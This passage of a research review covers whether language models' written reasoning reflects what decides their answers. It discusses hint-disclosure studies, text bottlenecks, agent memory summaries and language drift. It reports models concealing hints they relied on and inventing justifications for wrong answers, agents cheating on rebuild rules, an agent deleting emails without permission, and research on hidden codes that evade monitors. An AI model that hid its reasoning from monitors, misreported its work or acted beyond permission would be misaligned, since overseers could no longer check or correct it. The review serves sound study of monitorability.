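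Results were better on harder mathematics. On the most difficult level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Both measures rose with an accuracy gain of 45 points, so the 50-point mark applies to the puzzles and isn't a general threshold.

However, higher scores don't guarantee correct reasoning. In the paper's example of reasoning after training on MATH, the task is to find the area of a region that is a square with diagonals of length 3. The model's text instead describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area, so the final answer of 4.5 is correct.

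### Two remedies

The first remedy was a small amount of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write worked solutions. They fine-tuned on the reasoning in these solutions but not the answers, then trained on outcomes as before. The table shows the approximate final scores.

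| Worked solutions used | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of them. This suggests that the outcome reward can maintain useful reasoning once the model has some. But the worked solutions also taught the model methods for solving the puzzles, so greater reliance on the text may not explain all of the gain.

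The second remedy needs no worked solutions. The researchers added one of the two scores to the outcome reward, and a weight of 1.0 worked best for each. Training on either score generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same. To check that the model wasn't passing the sufficiency test by copying the question into its reasoning, they removed paraphrases of the question from the reasoning, and sufficiency still improved.

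The new reasoning was more concrete, but not always more sensible. In one puzzle, the model had to work out how many swaps would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. After training with the causal importance reward, it filled two lists with apparently arbitrary numbers and answered 557.

*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from a separate group, tested both rewards on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters and got a worse result for causal importance. With that reward, the average length of the reasoning fell to 316 tokens, from 1,890 with the outcome reward alone, and the share of informative steps fell from 52% to 31%. Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles fell from 41.8% to 34.2%, while the sufficiency reward raised it to 43.8%.

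Their explanation is that a model can raise its causal importance score by making its answer easier to disturb, for example by writing so little useful text that the answer is partly a guess. The two groups' results may differ because their models had different starting points. In the earlier experiments, outcome training had left the reasoning nearly empty on the tasks used, so almost any concrete content was an improvement.

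The second group instead shuffled the lines of the reasoning and rewarded the model according to how much this lowered the probability of its answer. With this reward, accuracy on the unfamiliar puzzles reached 46.8% and the reasoning stayed long. But shuffling works only for text whose order matters. If the lender's note were a list of separate facts, it would score near zero even if the reader relied on every one. Another approach is to reward the mutual information between text and answer, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

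### What tests that cut or alter the text can show

Low causal importance means that the answer settled early, which seems to be common. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that when models were forced to answer partway through their reasoning, the answer often stopped changing with a large part of the reasoning still to come. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cautions that such tests show only what a model would answer if made to stop. The later text might still help the model judge its confidence or answer a follow-up question.

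An early answer can also have a correct explanation. Suppose the annual report mentions that the company has filed for bankruptcy. The reader would predict default before reading the note, so the note's causal importance would be close to zero, even if it correctly gave the filing as the reason.

Conversely, a reader can depend on a text that omits the decisive reason. Suppose the writer treats a company as risky because of the country it is based in, but writes that its management is weak. If the reader relies on that phrase, deleting it changes the forecast, so the note has high causal importance. But nobody could learn from the note that the country was the real reason. *Do models say what they learn?* reports that its models learned to decide entirely on attributes such as nationality or gender, but rarely named them in their reasoning.

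Some researchers insert errors into the text instead of cutting it short, which can mislead in another way. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the last third of worked solutions to GSM8K problems, which lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed the closing line that stated the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The model had mostly been copying that line, so the test had detected its reliance on the written answer rather than on the calculation.

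Garcia also recommends testing the model on the question alone. If it does just as well without the solution, its tolerance of corrupted steps is no evidence about how it uses them.

### Do models disclose the hints they use?

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning omits something that influenced its answer by planting an influence themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out was, on average, substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

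Anthropic expected that training on harder problems would make a model rely more on its reasoning and so disclose more. It trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming tasks, rewarding only the outcome. Disclosure first rose from its starting level by 63% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and by 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Despite much more training, it then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

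In another experiment, the hints pointed to wrong answers and training rewarded the model for choosing them. It learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test settings it disclosed using the hints less than 2% of the time. It often made up an argument for the wrong option. Training didn't correct this because, as in the bypass argument, the reward depended only on the chosen letter, so an honest account scored the same as an invented one.

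These results concern models from early 2025, and later measurements vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted disclosure better than its size did. Results vary between studies partly because the studies use different criteria for disclosure. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

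The rewards from the previous experiments also changed how often the model disclosed hints that had influenced its answers. In the *CRoS* tests, the Gemma model disclosed such hints 20.2% of the time before training and 18.8% after ordinary outcome training. Adding the causal importance reward lowered the rate to 10.7%, while adding the shuffling reward raised it to 34.0%. However, the model trained with the shuffling reward was also the most sycophantic of those tested.

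An omitted hint doesn't prove that the rest of the explanation is false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that any short account of a large parallel computation has to leave things out, so an omission may only make the account incomplete. They also warn that training on tests for omitted hints could teach models to mention hints without making their explanations reflect what decided the answer. Their point about omissions seems right for single cases. But if a hint changed the answer and the explanation gives other reasons for it, the omission is serious for anyone trying to check the decision.

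In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) investigated why disclosure rises early and then stalls. They trained two small reasoning models for 800 steps and measured how accurately another model could tell from the reasoning whether a planted cue had influenced the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, this accuracy rose by an average of 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 steps, depending on the training data. The average change over the remaining 500 steps was between −0.04 and +0.09. Varied data helped, and so did tasks that required the model to follow explicit instructions.

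The early gain doesn't seem to come from greater reliance on the reasoning. Models whose reasoning was easier to monitor paid more attention to the prompt when answering and less to what they had written. Xiong and colleagues link the gain to less varied output, which may be easier for a monitor to interpret. They acknowledge that attention is an imperfect guide to what a model uses.

### When the answer needs the text

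A model can't bypass its text if it needs the text to work out the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the altered step led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The type of alteration explained little of the difference. The same alteration, changing a number, led to a wrong answer about 16 times as often on difficult arithmetic as on GSM8K.

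However, a model that answers correctly after a step is altered may have ignored the step, or it may have read and corrected it. A judge model classed between 4% and 89% of such cases as ignoring the step, depending on its instructions. These results are therefore better evidence that models use their reasoning on hard tasks than that they ignore it on easy ones.

In *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) offer a theoretical account of why written steps help more on some tasks than on others. They count how many examples a simple learner needs before it can predict the end of a chain of steps. Suppose each step goes to the right state with probability 0.9 and the wrong state with probability 0.1, a gap of 0.8. After ten steps the gap is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so predicting the end directly takes about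 55 times as many examples as learning one step. If every step follows the same rule, each worked example also shows that rule ten times. This extra benefit disappears when the steps follow different rules, and writing them out may then not help at all.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave models mathematics problems they could not solve on their own, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required a calculation that the model couldn't do without writing it out. In 21,272 runs with the second kind of clue, METR found only three in which a model plausibly hid both the calculation and its use of the clue.

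METR's standard was looser than Anthropic's. A model passed if it showed its main steps, even if it attributed them to a dream instead of the clue. Under the stricter standard, which required acknowledging the clue, the models were unreliable even with complex clues. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models follow the clues consistently. The result therefore shows that the steps usually appear in the text when the model needs them, but the text may misreport where they came from.

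The text is necessary only if the method the model actually uses is too hard to carry out without writing. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that models disclosed less on harder questions. A graduate-level physics question is difficult, but copying a hinted letter is easy, and a model that can't solve the question has more to gain from copying. Predicting defaults is also hard, but if the annual report quotes a credit rating, the reader can use that in one step.

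Dhoot (2026), in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, repeated the comparison on 11 newer models. More often than chance would explain, the models followed simple hints without disclosing them, but this excess nearly disappeared when using the hint required a calculation. This doesn't show that the models couldn't have hidden their use of the harder hints, because some may have ignored those hints after being unable or unwilling to work them out. Dhoot also found that the need for written reasoning differs between models on the same task. It can probably change during training too, since models in the puzzle experiments learned some tasks just as well without reasoning. A text that was useful early in training could therefore become unnecessary by the end.

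## What changes when the reader sees only the text?

A text bottleneck prevents a bypass by giving the reader only the text. In the lender's case, two companies with identical notes get identical forecasts, no matter how much their annual reports differ. If the writer leaves out a pending lawsuit, the reader can't account for it.

The bottleneck also restores the training signal that a bypass removes. An informative note now gets a higher reward on average than a blank page, unless the reader ignores the note and gives every company the same forecast. One way around the note remains, because the reader may have learned in training what happened to a well-known company that the note names.

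A bottleneck doesn't control how the writer arrived at its text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 17 bits, so even a 50-token text could carry 850 bits, far more than the 2 bits needed to choose among four options. A writer that already has the answer can therefore state it in the text. This is called answer leakage when the text gives the answer without the reasons for it.

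### Markovian training

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through such a bottleneck. The name comes from Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the current one. For each question, the model writes a text of at most 50 to 150 tokens, depending on the task. A program then removes the question, and the same model assigns a probability to the known answer y* given only the text. A frozen copy of the original model does the same with a text of its own, z′. The reward is

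$$R=\ln\pi_\theta(y^*\mid z)-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*\mid z')$$

If the trained model gives the answer a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives it 0.2, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.10. The model writes several texts for each question, but the frozen copy writes only one, so its score is the same in every reward in the group. That score therefore cancels when training subtracts the group's average reward, as the no-thought baseline does in RLP.

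The update weights both terms of the policy gradient equally. Leaving out the term that trains the reader lowered average accuracy from 66.6% to 62.0%, although it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 57.1% to 62.2%. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 keeps the texts close to what the frozen copy would write.

Viteri and colleagues compared this model with one they trained the same way but allowed to see the question when it answered. The table shows accuracy in per cent. SVAMP contains simple word problems, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and the arithmetic task is to add 15 numbers.

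| Task | Original model | Reader sees only the text | Reader also sees the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| SVAMP | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| Arithmetic | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Average | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 |

The bottleneck lowers scores by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with nearly all of the drop coming from MMLU and GSM8K. The other differences are within the margin of error. MMLU scores may drop most because the questions test knowledge in many fields. The reader can use its own knowledge directly when it sees the question, but behind the bottleneck it depends on the writer to pass on the right part of the question.

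The improvements over the original model are harder to interpret. The original model scored 21.4% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four options, so it clearly had trouble with the test conditions. On one addition problem, the frozen copy filled its text with general advice about adding and never started the sum. The trained model added the numbers one at a time and reached the correct total. Much of the improvement probably comes from learning to do the work within a tight limit. The method also works better on some tasks than others. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K, but only from 0.0% to 0.5% on the arithmetic task.

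To test how much each model relied on its text, Viteri and colleagues deleted tokens, replaced characters or digits, and cut off the beginning or end. On most tasks, this damage reduced the performance of the model behind the bottleneck more. Its accuracy fell by 25.0 percentage points more than the other model's on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. When the task was to continue a Wikipedia article, its extra loss in log-probability grew from 0.24 with a fifth of the text damaged to 0.98 with all of it damaged.

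The design should produce a larger loss, since a reader that still has the question can use it when the text is damaged. The test confirms that the bottleneck works, but it doesn't show that the text contains good reasons. Arithmetic was the exception, with a difference of 1.5 points in the other direction. Both models lost about half of their correct answers there when a fifth of the characters were replaced. Neither model can add 15 numbers in one go, so even the one that could see the question depended on its written sums.

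### Does transfer to another model rule out a hidden code?

A writer and reader that share weights might develop a private code that only they interpret correctly. Viteri and colleagues checked for this by giving Llama's texts on GSM8K to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. As training progressed, all three gave higher probabilities to the correct answers. The researchers conclude that the texts contain reasoning in natural language, because GPT-2 couldn't have decoded a sophisticated hidden message.

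The transfer to GPT-2 is evidence that the answer isn't written in a form only Llama can read. It is weaker evidence about the reasoning, because the published examples state the answer. The arithmetic text ends with "The answer is 761", and a GSM8K text about two frogs concludes that the larger one weighs 108 pounds more. GPT-2 could raise the probability of 761 by copying the number, even if every earlier line were nonsense. A better test would delete the sentence that gives the answer, as Garcia did with worked solutions, and check whether the rest still helps GPT-2.

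The Wikipedia task gives better evidence, because the 50-token text is too short to contain the 100 tokens that follow. Texts by a trained Mistral model also became more useful to Llama, which had not trained with it. In one example, the original model commented on the article's formal style, while the trained Llama model wrote a plain summary of the passage about cell death. This is good evidence that ordinary words carried useful information. The texts could still contain a code that carries extra information, because other models could benefit without using all of the text.

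Viteri and colleagues also acknowledge that the text need not describe how the model found the answer, even though their method makes it sufficient for predicting that answer. The model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a plausible derivation. They consider this unlikely in practice because of the KL penalty and the length cap. That seems reasonable for the sum of 15 numbers, but less so for easy questions. "The answer is B" is short, and the frozen copy would give it a high probability, so neither restriction discourages a model that has already worked out the answer from stating it.

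### When the original no longer fits

Viteri and colleagues removed the question deliberately. In many AI agents, the program deletes earlier material because it no longer fits in the context window, and the agent continues from a memory or summary that it wrote for itself.

MemAgent overwrites its memory about 700 times while reading a document of 3.5 million tokens, so a fact from the first page has to be kept through nearly all of these updates. If each update had a 0.999 probability of keeping the fact, the fact would remain at the end only about half the time. Yu and colleagues still found only a modest drop in accuracy at that length. The same procedure without reinforcement learning was much less reliable on long documents, which suggests that the final reward taught the model what to keep.

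In another test, the researchers put half of the key facts at the start of the document and half at the end, so the model had to keep the early facts in its memory through all the updates in between. Accuracy was about the same as with randomly placed facts. The model's input includes the question at every memory update, which makes it easier to pick out the relevant facts.

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) applied a bottleneck to reasoning. The model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens. A program then deletes everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning and the last 4,000. The model writes up to 4,000 more, and the cycle repeats until the model has finished or written 24,000 tokens. There is no separate summary, so anything important has to appear in the last 4,000 tokens before each deletion.

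A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or slightly beat one trained with all 24,000 tokens in view. It also kept improving when the researchers let it reason for up to 128,000 tokens, while the other model levelled off near its training limit. The main practical benefit is that compute grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning instead of its square. For reasoning that averages about 95,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 months on one H100 chip, compared with 27 for the standard method.

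It is less clear how much the model learned about writing text it could use after the deletions. Even before reinforcement learning, it did about as well with the deletions as without them, so its reasoning must already have repeated most of what it needed. Learning is easier to see in a stricter version that carried over only about 1,000 tokens. That model scored much lower at first and improved during training, but it still scored below the others.

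Some tasks require more information at one time than the bottleneck can hold, and a longer sequence of steps doesn't help. A crossword solver, for example, has to remember every word it has filled in. Two larger models, tested without further training, solved 7 × 7 crosswords about as well with deletions as without them, but did worse with deletions on 14 × 14 crosswords.

### One reward for several segments

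Each deletion splits a run into segments, but only the last segment ends in a score. MemAgent gives all its memory updates the same credit, so if the seventh of 12 updates loses the key fact and the answer is wrong, training discourages the first six as much as the seventh. The Markovian Thinker shares its reward in the same way.

The training program also has to account for the deletions. *Continuous Context Management* (2026) describes how MEM1, a memory agent from 2025, joins the segments of a run into one long text for training. A mask then restricts each token to the context the model had when it wrote that token. Without the mask, the model would learn to continue its work with the deleted text still visible.

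*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents to write their own summaries. When an agent has fewer than 10,240 tokens of context left, a program prompts it for a summary. The agent then continues with only the task, the summary and its two most recent turns. The reward depends on whether the agent completes the task. Li and colleagues chose not to score the summaries, because a hand-made measure might not reflect which details the agent will need.

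They use a learned value network to estimate an advantage for each token. If the program treated each segment separately, the final reward would appear to arrive immediately after every summary, and early summaries would get too much credit. The method therefore multiplies a segment's advantages by

$$(\gamma\lambda)^{N}$$

where N is the number of tokens the agent writes in later segments, γ is 1 and λ is slightly below 1. If λ is 1 − 1/30,000 and 20,000 tokens follow, the advantages shrink to about half.

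The next table shows the percentage of tasks that GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters) and GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion) solved when they were allowed to summarise. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on fixing bugs in real software, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests them on command-line tasks.

| Reinforcement learning | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
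| None | 59.8 | 21.3 | 50.5 | 13.5 |
| Without summaries | 62.5 | 23.6 | 48.2 | 12.4 |
| With summaries, but no updates on their tokens | 64.5 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 12.4 |
| With summaries, updating all tokens | 66.4 | 26.2 | 56.0 | 20.2 |

The last two rows show separately the effects of learning to use a summary and learning to write one. Training the model to write summaries added less than 2 points on SWE-bench, or three to four of the 200 sampled tasks. On Terminal-Bench it added 4.5 and 7.8 points. In a separate test, the researchers kept the coding agent fixed, and its SWE-bench score ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% depending on which model wrote the summaries.

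Dividing the credit also seems to help. Without the discount for later segments, GLM-4.5-Air scored 63.0% and 22.5%. A version of SUPO, an earlier method that gives every segment the same advantage, scored 61.8% and 21.3%. But SUPO also estimates advantages from groups of runs rather than with a value network, so uniform credit may not explain the whole difference.

The summaries grew longer during training if the reward applied to their tokens, and shorter if it didn't. This growth is the opposite of what Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw on proofs, where the reasoning shrank to almost nothing. A model can attempt a proof without writing its reasoning first, but a coding agent that has lost its earlier context needs the summary as a record of what it has already done.

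This kind of training is now used beyond small experiments. Li and colleagues report that their method was used in training GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter open model. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes a similar process for Composer, the model behind the coding tool Cursor.

### What a bounded note leaves out

*MaxIM* (2026) points out that training a summariser on the task reward would, in principle, produce the best possible compression, but in long tasks the reward often comes too rarely and too late to teach the summariser which details matter. Even if training worked perfectly, "best" would mean best for the scored task. Suppose the lender's note can include four facts, each taking 40 tokens, and their effects on the forecast add up.

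| Fact | Gain in average log score |
|---|---|
| A large loan falls due in March | 0.12 |
| The largest customer has left | 0.10 |
| A lawsuit is pending | 0.04 |
| The company dumps waste illegally | 0.00 |

With a limit of 80 tokens, the best note contains the first two facts. At 120 tokens it also includes the lawsuit, and replacing the lawsuit with the dumping would lower the reward by 0.04. At 160 tokens all four facts fit, but the reward is the same with or without the dumping. A tight limit therefore excludes such a fact, and even under a looser limit there is no reward for including it. A regulator, or a bank that refuses to finance polluters, would need that fact but couldn't tell from the shorter note that it was missing.

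In MemAgent, the model sees the question while it writes its memory, and the memory only has to help it answer that question. The same memory may be useless for the next question about the same document.

Training on outcomes can make the text more accurate when the scored task depends on that accuracy. Li and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5, rate the agents' summaries from 0 to 5 on 79 coding tasks. Agents trained with summaries scored higher than agents trained without them on accuracy about the task's requirements (4.00 versus 3.67), accuracy about the current state of the code (3.53 versus 3.28), and overall (3.52 versus 3.30). The 95% interval for the overall improvement, 0.02 to 0.42, barely excludes zero.

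The weaker summaries in that study also distorted what had happened. Some gave the wrong reason for a failed test. Others presented temporary debugging changes as the final solution, or described the work as complete because the tests passed, even though the code broke an explicit requirement. In one run, the summary listed an old database failure as the current problem, although a later test had succeeded. The agent kept trying to fix the database and failed the task.

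Memory updates seem to leave out information much more often than they distort it. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) had a model check updates for major errors. With its own method, which also verifies updates during training, 8.08% of updates left out something important, 0.14% corrupted a fact and 0.01% invented one. Some systems, such as ECHO in *Self-Credit* (2026), try to avoid distortion by having the agent select earlier turns to keep instead of summarising them. The selected turns receive the credit when a run succeeds. Copying a turn can't change its contents, but the agent can still leave out a turn that someone else would need.

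Instructions about how to do a task are particularly easy to lose. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no code derived from the original. The first summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth left out about two, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Once a summary had dropped a rule, later summaries had nothing to restore it from.

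GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. Salle and colleagues then examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch.

These findings suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task and drops the rules, which it needs only to continue correctly. This fits selection by usefulness, but the study didn't test whether training on outcomes caused the summaries to lose the rules. The lost rules also don't explain when agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first summary. An agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to write it down.

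Information lost in a summary can affect what an agent does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In all 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was summarised. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13, so losing it was a major cause but probably not the only one.

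Across three broader test settings, summarising methods kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Wang and colleagues raised this above 90% by using a separate program to extract the user's instructions and attach them to the summary. This works because a program can recognise an instruction before anyone needs it. The mention of illegal dumping in the lender's example is harder to preserve, because nobody may know it matters until a different question comes up, so the lender would have to keep the annual report to answer that question.

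## Does the text stay in readable language?

The summaries that dropped users' instructions were still in plain English, but rewarding the outcome doesn't guarantee plain English either. If the lender's reader forecasts equally well from "A large loan falls due in March" and "loan loan big March", both notes earn the same reward.

Ordinary wording can still survive training because the writer is more likely to produce it at the start. Suppose the writer produces the sentence 40% of the time and the jumble 1% of the time, and both lead to correct predictions 90% of the time, against an average of 65%. By the formula for the three notes, the gradients on their logits are 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 and 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so when rewards are equal, training mostly strengthens the wording that is already common.

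The sentence is less safe if the jumble works slightly better. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible writer gives each note a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x)\,e^{\,r(z)/\beta}$$

where r(z) is the average reward after note z. Suppose the jumble leads to a correct prediction 91% of the time instead of 90%. At β = 0.1, the value in Markovian training, the best writer still prefers the sentence by about 36 to 1. At β = 0.001, a common setting for reasoning models, it prefers the jumble by about 550 to 1. Apart from a strong penalty, the main protection is a reader that needs grammar and predicts worse without it.

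Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that an outcome reward sets no limit on language drift, the movement of a model's text away from human language. They imagine a model that writes the least human-like reasoning possible and then gives the most likely answer. Blending more of this model into the original increases drift without limit and never lowers the reward. Supervised fine-tuning keeps drift below a fixed limit because it pulls the model towards a fixed set of examples. The proof leaves out the KL penalty, and it shows that unlimited drift is possible under an outcome reward, not that training usually causes it.

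### Negotiators, quiz questions and prompts

Researchers saw this drift well before today's reasoning models. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to divide books, hats and balls between them by chatting. The agents first imitated 5,808 dialogues between people, then practised with each other, with the value of the items they won as the reward. When the researchers updated both agents, the language diverged from human language, though the paper gives no measurements of this. To prevent it, they froze one agent and followed every four reward updates with one update on the human dialogues. The trained agent's perplexity on human messages then rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

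Freezing the model that reads the text doesn't keep the text readable if that model doesn't need grammatical input. In *Ask the Right Questions*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) trained a model to rewrite clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* for a frozen question-answering system. The reward was the overlap between the system's answer and the correct one. One clue described the count who influenced Gandhi and wrote *War and Peace*. Before reinforcement learning, the model rewrote it as "Who influenced count wrote war?" Afterwards, it wrote "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?"

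The stranger questions, rewritten after training, led to better answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the system's answers scored 36.8 with these rewrites, compared with 31.0 with the early, mostly grammatical rewrites and 34.6 with the original clues reduced to keywords. In a separate paraphrasing test, the model's overlap with human wording fell from 11.4 to 8.6.

*Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (2018), a later study by the same team, found that 99.8% of the rewrites began with "What is name". The model also repeated informative words, preferred singular forms to plurals, and sometimes invented words, such as "densey" for "dense". The researchers suspect that the frozen system worked mainly by matching the question to short passages of text. Repeating a rare word or simplifying its ending would make a match more likely, while good grammar would help little.

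In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to write prompts of two to five tokens, which they gave to a frozen language model with each input. With the five-token prompts, the model classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly, compared with 82.8% for a prompt written by a person. The best prompts were often gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" for changing the sentiment of a sentence. When the researchers restricted the network to fluent prompts, the score for preserving the sentence's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4.

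These prompts also worked on models that weren't used in training. Prompts learned with small models did about as well or better on larger ones, but accuracy dropped sharply when prompts learned with large models were used on smaller ones. So a text's success with a second model is no evidence that a person can read it, though Viteri and colleagues took such success as evidence against a hidden code.

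More recent models can read strange text too. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) used a search program to find garbled versions of ordinary passages, and several models could answer questions about them. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, got a similar result without search or training by prompting models to compress text into abbreviations and symbols. Having a capable model read the text is therefore a weak safeguard for its grammar, because the model can understand ungrammatical text.

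### How search systems write queries now

Developers still train query writers on results. According to *DeepRetrieval* (2025), the usual rewards include how well the search engine finds the right documents and how good the final answer is. *QueStER* (2025) uses the first reward to train a model that writes keyword queries for BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query.

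Some systems also reward form. *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (2025) adds 0.2 to the reward if the output follows a required template, compared with 1 for a correct answer. *Annotation-Free Reinforcement Learning Query Rewriting via Verifiable Search Reward* (2025) penalises bad formatting and redundancy, which would presumably discourage repetitions like "peace peace". Neither paper's reward scores grammar. *SAGE* instead makes the model name one of five rewriting strategies with each query, so a person can see what the query is for even if its wording is odd.

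A query can be oddly worded and still be understandable. Librarians used to write Boolean queries, which join search terms with operators such as AND and OR, and a trained person could read them easily. *Boolean queries are all you need?* (2026) has language models write such queries from a prompt. These queries depart from ordinary English to follow the search engine's syntax, and the rules of that syntax are public. The rewriter's "What is name" had no such explanation, and Buck and colleagues could only guess at its purpose.

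### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with rewards only for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and answer in marked sections. The model's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

R1-Zero had only a weak KL penalty, with a strength of 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to changes since the last replacement. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or 26 of these periods. If a rare phrase became 1.5 times as likely in each period, it would end up about 38,000 times as likely as at the start.

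DeepSeek first fine-tuned R1, the released model, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the target language. If a correct answer is worth 1, writing a tenth of the words in another language lowers the total reward by 0.1, so it increases the expected total only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. DeepSeek reports that the language-consistency reward slightly reduced performance. In its test on a 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell a little.

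The loss may mean that mixing languages helps the model reason. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, traced the mixing in Chinese-English models to reinforcement learning on answers. When they forced a model to use one language, its accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. But *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that reasoning with more frequent switches was not significantly more accurate.

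The two findings are compatible. Blocking a trained model's usual next word may hurt it even if the other language is no better. Some language switches may also help while others hurt. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help or hurt, and using it to guide the model raised accuracy by 2.92 points.

### How readable is the reasoning?

Sullivan and Koller compared supervised and reinforcement learning directly. They trained three small models on GSM8K, either on human-written solutions or with DAPO on the answers alone, and repeated each run five times. To measure legibility, they cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points and asked three other models to guess the answer it was leading to, without showing them the question. In the table, a negative gap means the reasoning was less legible after reinforcement learning than after supervised training.

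| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Legibility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma, 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The gaps hardly changed when the researchers compared versions of similar accuracy. They attribute the drift to learning something new. Qwen could already solve most of these problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer, while Llama and Gemma had to find a method. For Llama and Gemma, runs that differed only in their random seed were also worse at following each other's reasoning than the supervised runs were, which suggests that each run had drifted in a different direction.

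This account is plausible, but it is based on one dataset and a single model that didn't drift. The supervised models were also copying human solutions, so one would expect their text to be easier to follow. The drift was also mild. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 for a dog, with a 30% discount. The Llama model wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", then took off the discount and correctly answered $70.

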